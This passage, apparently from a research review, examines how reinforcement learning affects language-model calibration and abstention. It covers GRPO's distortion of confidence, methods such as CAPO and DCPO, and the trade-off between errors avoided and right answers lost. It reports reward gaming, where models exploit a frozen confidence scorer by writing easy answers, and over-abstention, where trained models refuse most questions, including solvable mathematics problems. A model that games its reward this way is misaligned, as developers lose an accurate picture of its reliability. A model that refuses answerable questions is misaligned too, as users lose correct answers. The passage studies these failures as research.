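- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as before.
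- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably.

Freezing the original model helped here but caused the collapse in Intuitor. A fixed label is the answer to a specific problem, so a model can't match it by writing 0 every time, but a frozen confidence scorer will score whatever the model writes, including an irrelevant easy problem. SALU, RLCR and CalibraRL all use labels or an answer key as well as confidence, so none of them gives full reward for agreement or certainty alone.

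### How GRPO pushes probabilities to extremes

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They traced the overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

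Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half the responses in a group predict 80% while the other half predict 95%. The table shows how GRPO scores the overconfident responses:

| Outcome | How often | Score after subtracting the average | Score after also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 80% | +0.09 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 20% | −0.69 | −1 |
| Average over both | | −0.07 | +0.60 |

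The honest responses get the opposite scores. Without the division, training favours the honest prediction because the occasional large penalty outweighs the frequent small gains. The division makes the gains and the penalty the same size, so the prediction that scores higher more often becomes more common. The distortion grows as the predictions become more extreme.

In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available, 1% or 99%. The ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. The researchers then used real experimental results to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a given trait of human cells. Here the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which doesn't use this division, had an ECE of 0.038. Accuracy was nearly the same in every case, so a developer who measured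 only accuracy would have missed the problem.

*Rewarding Doubt* has a similar structure, because the model rates its confidence in an answer that is already fixed, and the same right-or-wrong outcome applies to every rating. The paper used PPO, and repeating its method with standard GRPO might produce a model that states only very high or very low confidence, which would make it hard to set a threshold for abstaining.

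In training aimed at abstention, this division cancelled penalties in ERT and caused excessive abstention in *EchoSpec*. Neither result concerns calibration, but both have the same cause and remedy.

### Does RLVR damage the confidence signal?

A reward for correct answers can affect confidence even if the model never reports it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table shows averages over five tests, before and after training:

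| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

ECE improved because the model got more answers right. The ranking of answers got worse by both measures, and stated confidence ended up little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Abstention depends on ranking, so for that purpose the decline matters more than the improvement in ECE.

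The researchers conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, but their evidence is mixed. They measured the gap between confidence and accuracy only in groups of answers where confidence was higher. The gap rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. They also report that average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. That figure can't describe the same responses as their results table, which gives an accuracy of 42.5% and an ECE of 0.370. Average confidence above 0.98 would exceed that accuracy by at least 0.55, and ECE can't be smaller than this difference.

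Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, independently found that ranking got worse during GRPO training on mathematics, even though they had removed the division by the standard deviation. Removing the division may fix a distorted scoring rule, but rewarding correctness still doesn't teach the model good ranking.

Their explanation is that GRPO raises the log-probability of right responses and lowers that of wrong ones, regardless of which pairs the model already ranks correctly. Suppose there are two pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong. If the right response's average log-probability is 3 higher than the wrong one's in the first pair and 1 lower in the second, the gaps add up to 2, but the model ranks only one pair correctly. If both gaps were +0.5, the model would rank both pairs correctly, but GRPO's objective would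 still favour the first case because the gaps in the second add up to only 1.

CAPO replaces this total with a penalty that falls mostly on pairs in the wrong order. With the setting used for the larger model, the penalty is 2.13 in the first situation and 0.63 in the second, so training now favours the second. CAPO also excludes right responses to which the original model assigned a very low probability, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigned a very high probability, because they may contain mostly sound reasoning.

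On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model's ranking score was 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after CAPO, and CAPO's accuracy was at least comparable to GRPO's. These scores are based on comparing responses to the same problem, but deciding when to abstain usually requires comparing confidence across questions. Wang and colleagues also withheld low-confidence answers and report that CAPO's remaining answers were more accurate than GRPO's at every share of questions answered.

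### Separate training for the answer and the confidence

Adding a confidence reward to a correctness reward can repair calibration but lower accuracy somewhat. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.139 on average, but it solved 32.8% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and across all five tests RLCR's accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

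RLCR's reward gives a model no incentive to answer less accurately, so a loss of accuracy needs another explanation. The researchers show that a training step that reduces a model's overconfidence can also make correct answers less likely if confidence and correctness depend on the same parts of the response.

Their remedy, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately and applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns. The confidence target combines whether that answer was right with how many answers in the group were right. DCPO's average accuracy was 60.8%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also treats calibration as something developers have to train for. Its method reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and adjusts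 that probability directly, which avoids the randomness of sampling a written confidence. The paper reports that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those it compared.

These remedies have been tested on mathematics and programming, where every problem has an answer. They could give a developer a better confidence score for deciding when a model should abstain, but the score would still estimate whether an answer matches the answer key. If the key contains an answer that isn't in the passage, better calibration won't reveal the mismatch.

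### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement between samples fails as a measure of knowledge when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30%. With 32 samples, the wrong answer will nearly always win the vote. Majority-vote training then rewards the wrong answer and makes the right one less common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

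The remedies for collapse don't correct errors that the model repeats. Freezing the original model's majority answers, as Shafayat and colleagues do, makes its repeated errors permanent labels. Selecting problems by how strongly the samples agree would also keep these errors in the training set. Both remedies work when the most common answer is usually right, as it often is in mathematics. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, training on the most common answer gave 82.0% accuracy on GSM8K, almost the same as the 82.6% from training on the answer key.

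Agreement among a model's answers also stops being a useful warning of errors once the model has trained on it. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers, its accuracy held up, but for nearly every problem it came to give the same answer each time it was sampled. Confidence measured by repeated sampling would then be almost complete for right and wrong answers alike.

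When a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question, errors can cluster on a plausible wrong answer that does appear in it, as they did in SQuAD 2.0. Researchers have not measured whether rewarding agreement among sampled answers makes such errors more common. Labeling the question as unanswerable from the passage would correct the reward, however strongly the samples agree.

### Confidence in a remembered answer

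A model can also be justifiably confident in an answer that the supplied text doesn't contain. If it learned the treaty's name in its original training, its token probabilities will be high, its samples will agree, and its stated confidence may be well calibrated. These signals indicate how likely the answer is to be true, but they don't measure whether the text supports it.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) offers a way to tell these cases apart. One language model judges whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. Another judges whether the response is correct, abstains or is wrong. Putting the two judgements together gives six cases:

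| Documents | Response matches the answer key | Response abstains | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Probably a supported answer | Possibly over-abstention | Misreading or other error |
| Insufficient | Remembered or guessed | Correct use of the documents | Fabrication |

An ordinary accuracy score puts both cells in the first column together and gives them full credit. (Anyone reusing the paper's prompts should check them first. One of them, as printed, defines "sufficient" as documents that are not sufficient, and "insufficient" as the reverse.)

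Rewards that rely on an answer key, such as those of TruthRL, RLCR and CalibraRL, have the same blind spot. SALU's penalty instead relies on labels for unanswerable questions, so a confident remembered answer would receive an especially large penalty even if it were true.

None of these training studies reports how often its model answered from memory when the passage didn't support the answer. RLEC's surprisingly high accuracy on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed suggests that this could happen often, though the remaining text may sometimes have been enough to answer the question.

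A developer could test for this by asking each question three times, first with the original passage, then with the answer removed from it, and then with the answer replaced by an invented name. A model that relies on the text should give the original name, then abstain, then give the invented one. If it gives the original name every time, it is answering from memory. For a general assistant, a reply such as "The passage doesn't give the name, but I believe it was..." might be better than abstaining. A reward that scores only the final answer can't teach a model to separate what it read in the passage from what it remembers.

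### How many right answers does abstention cost?

Over-abstention is the best-documented failure of training models to abstain. In the extreme case, a search agent stops searching and refuses almost every question. Usually the problem is harder to notice, because the error rate falls and that looks like progress.

The earlier studies' results make it possible to compare how many right answers a model lost for each error it avoided. The last column shows what would have happened if the model in the "before" condition had abstained at random, losing right and wrong answers in proportion to how common they were:

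| Change | Errors avoided per 100 questions | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Right answers lost per error avoided | If abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA-RL: fixed reward of 0 → γ = 0.2 | 15.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| TruthRL: two-valued → three-valued reward | 29 | 8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| AWA-RL: γ = 0.2 → γ = 1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| RLEC, 4B: 10% target → 90% target | 16 | 14 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
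| Llama 3 8B: TruthRL → CalibraRL | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Every method did better than random abstention, so the models had learned something about which questions they would get wrong. As a model abstains more, it tends to lose more right answers for each error it avoids. In AWA-RL, the first increase in abstention removed nearly seven errors for each right answer lost, and the next removed fewer than two.

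Whether it is worth losing right answers to avoid errors depends on how much harm an error does. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, losing one right answer to avoid one error leaves the user no better off, and this is roughly what happened to Llama with CalibraRL. In a medical setting, where an error might do nine times as much harm, the same trade would be a large improvement. These figures include changes in the models' ability as well as their willingness to answer, and almost all the questions had answers in the key. We can therefore infer little from them about how many correct answers a model must lose to stop fabricating when a passage lacks the answer.

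Measures of over-abstention also miss models that avoid errors by making fewer claims, as Wang, Yang and colleagues' models did in long responses.

### Does abstention transfer to other kinds of question?

Training can make a model abstain more on unfamiliar questions without making it better at judging when to abstain. The SUM models abstained at high rates on SelfAware, but the study had no ordinary factual questions for comparison, so it is unclear whether the models judged better when to abstain or just abstained more.

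TruthRL's supervised baseline shows how a habit of abstaining can spread from one kind of question to another. After training on factual questions, it abstained on nearly all school mathematics problems, most of which the reinforcement learning version could solve. The supervised version would have scored very well on an evaluation that contained only unanswerable mathematics problems.

Abstention can also fail to carry over to new situations. Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning improved recall in most scenarios but not on questions with missing context. Removing the "I don't know" instruction undid the training of Wang, Yang and colleagues' model, though this is a much smaller change than a new kind of question.

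Training on beyond-knowledge questions will probably transfer poorly to context-unanswerable ones. Suppose a model learns to abstain whenever its confidence is below 50%. It then reads the conservation passage and gives "Bald Eagle Protection Act" a confidence of 72%, because the name fits the question and appears in the text. Since 72% is above the threshold, the model answers. It needs to check whether the passage connects that name with the 1937 treaty, and it can't practice this on trivia questions that come without a passage.

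Transfer in the other direction has different problems. A model that learns to look for a missing quantity in a mathematics problem will find nothing missing in "Who signed the 1937 whaling treaty for the United States?", because the question is complete and the model just doesn't know the answer. Abstain-R1's reward even encourages guessing in this situation.

To measure transfer, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on questions beyond its knowledge and another on questions that the supplied context doesn't answer, then test both copies on both kinds. Each test would also need similar answerable questions, preferably created by restoring the missing sentence to the same passage. Comparing a model's responses with and without that sentence would show whether it had noticed the missing fact or had only become more reluctant to answer.
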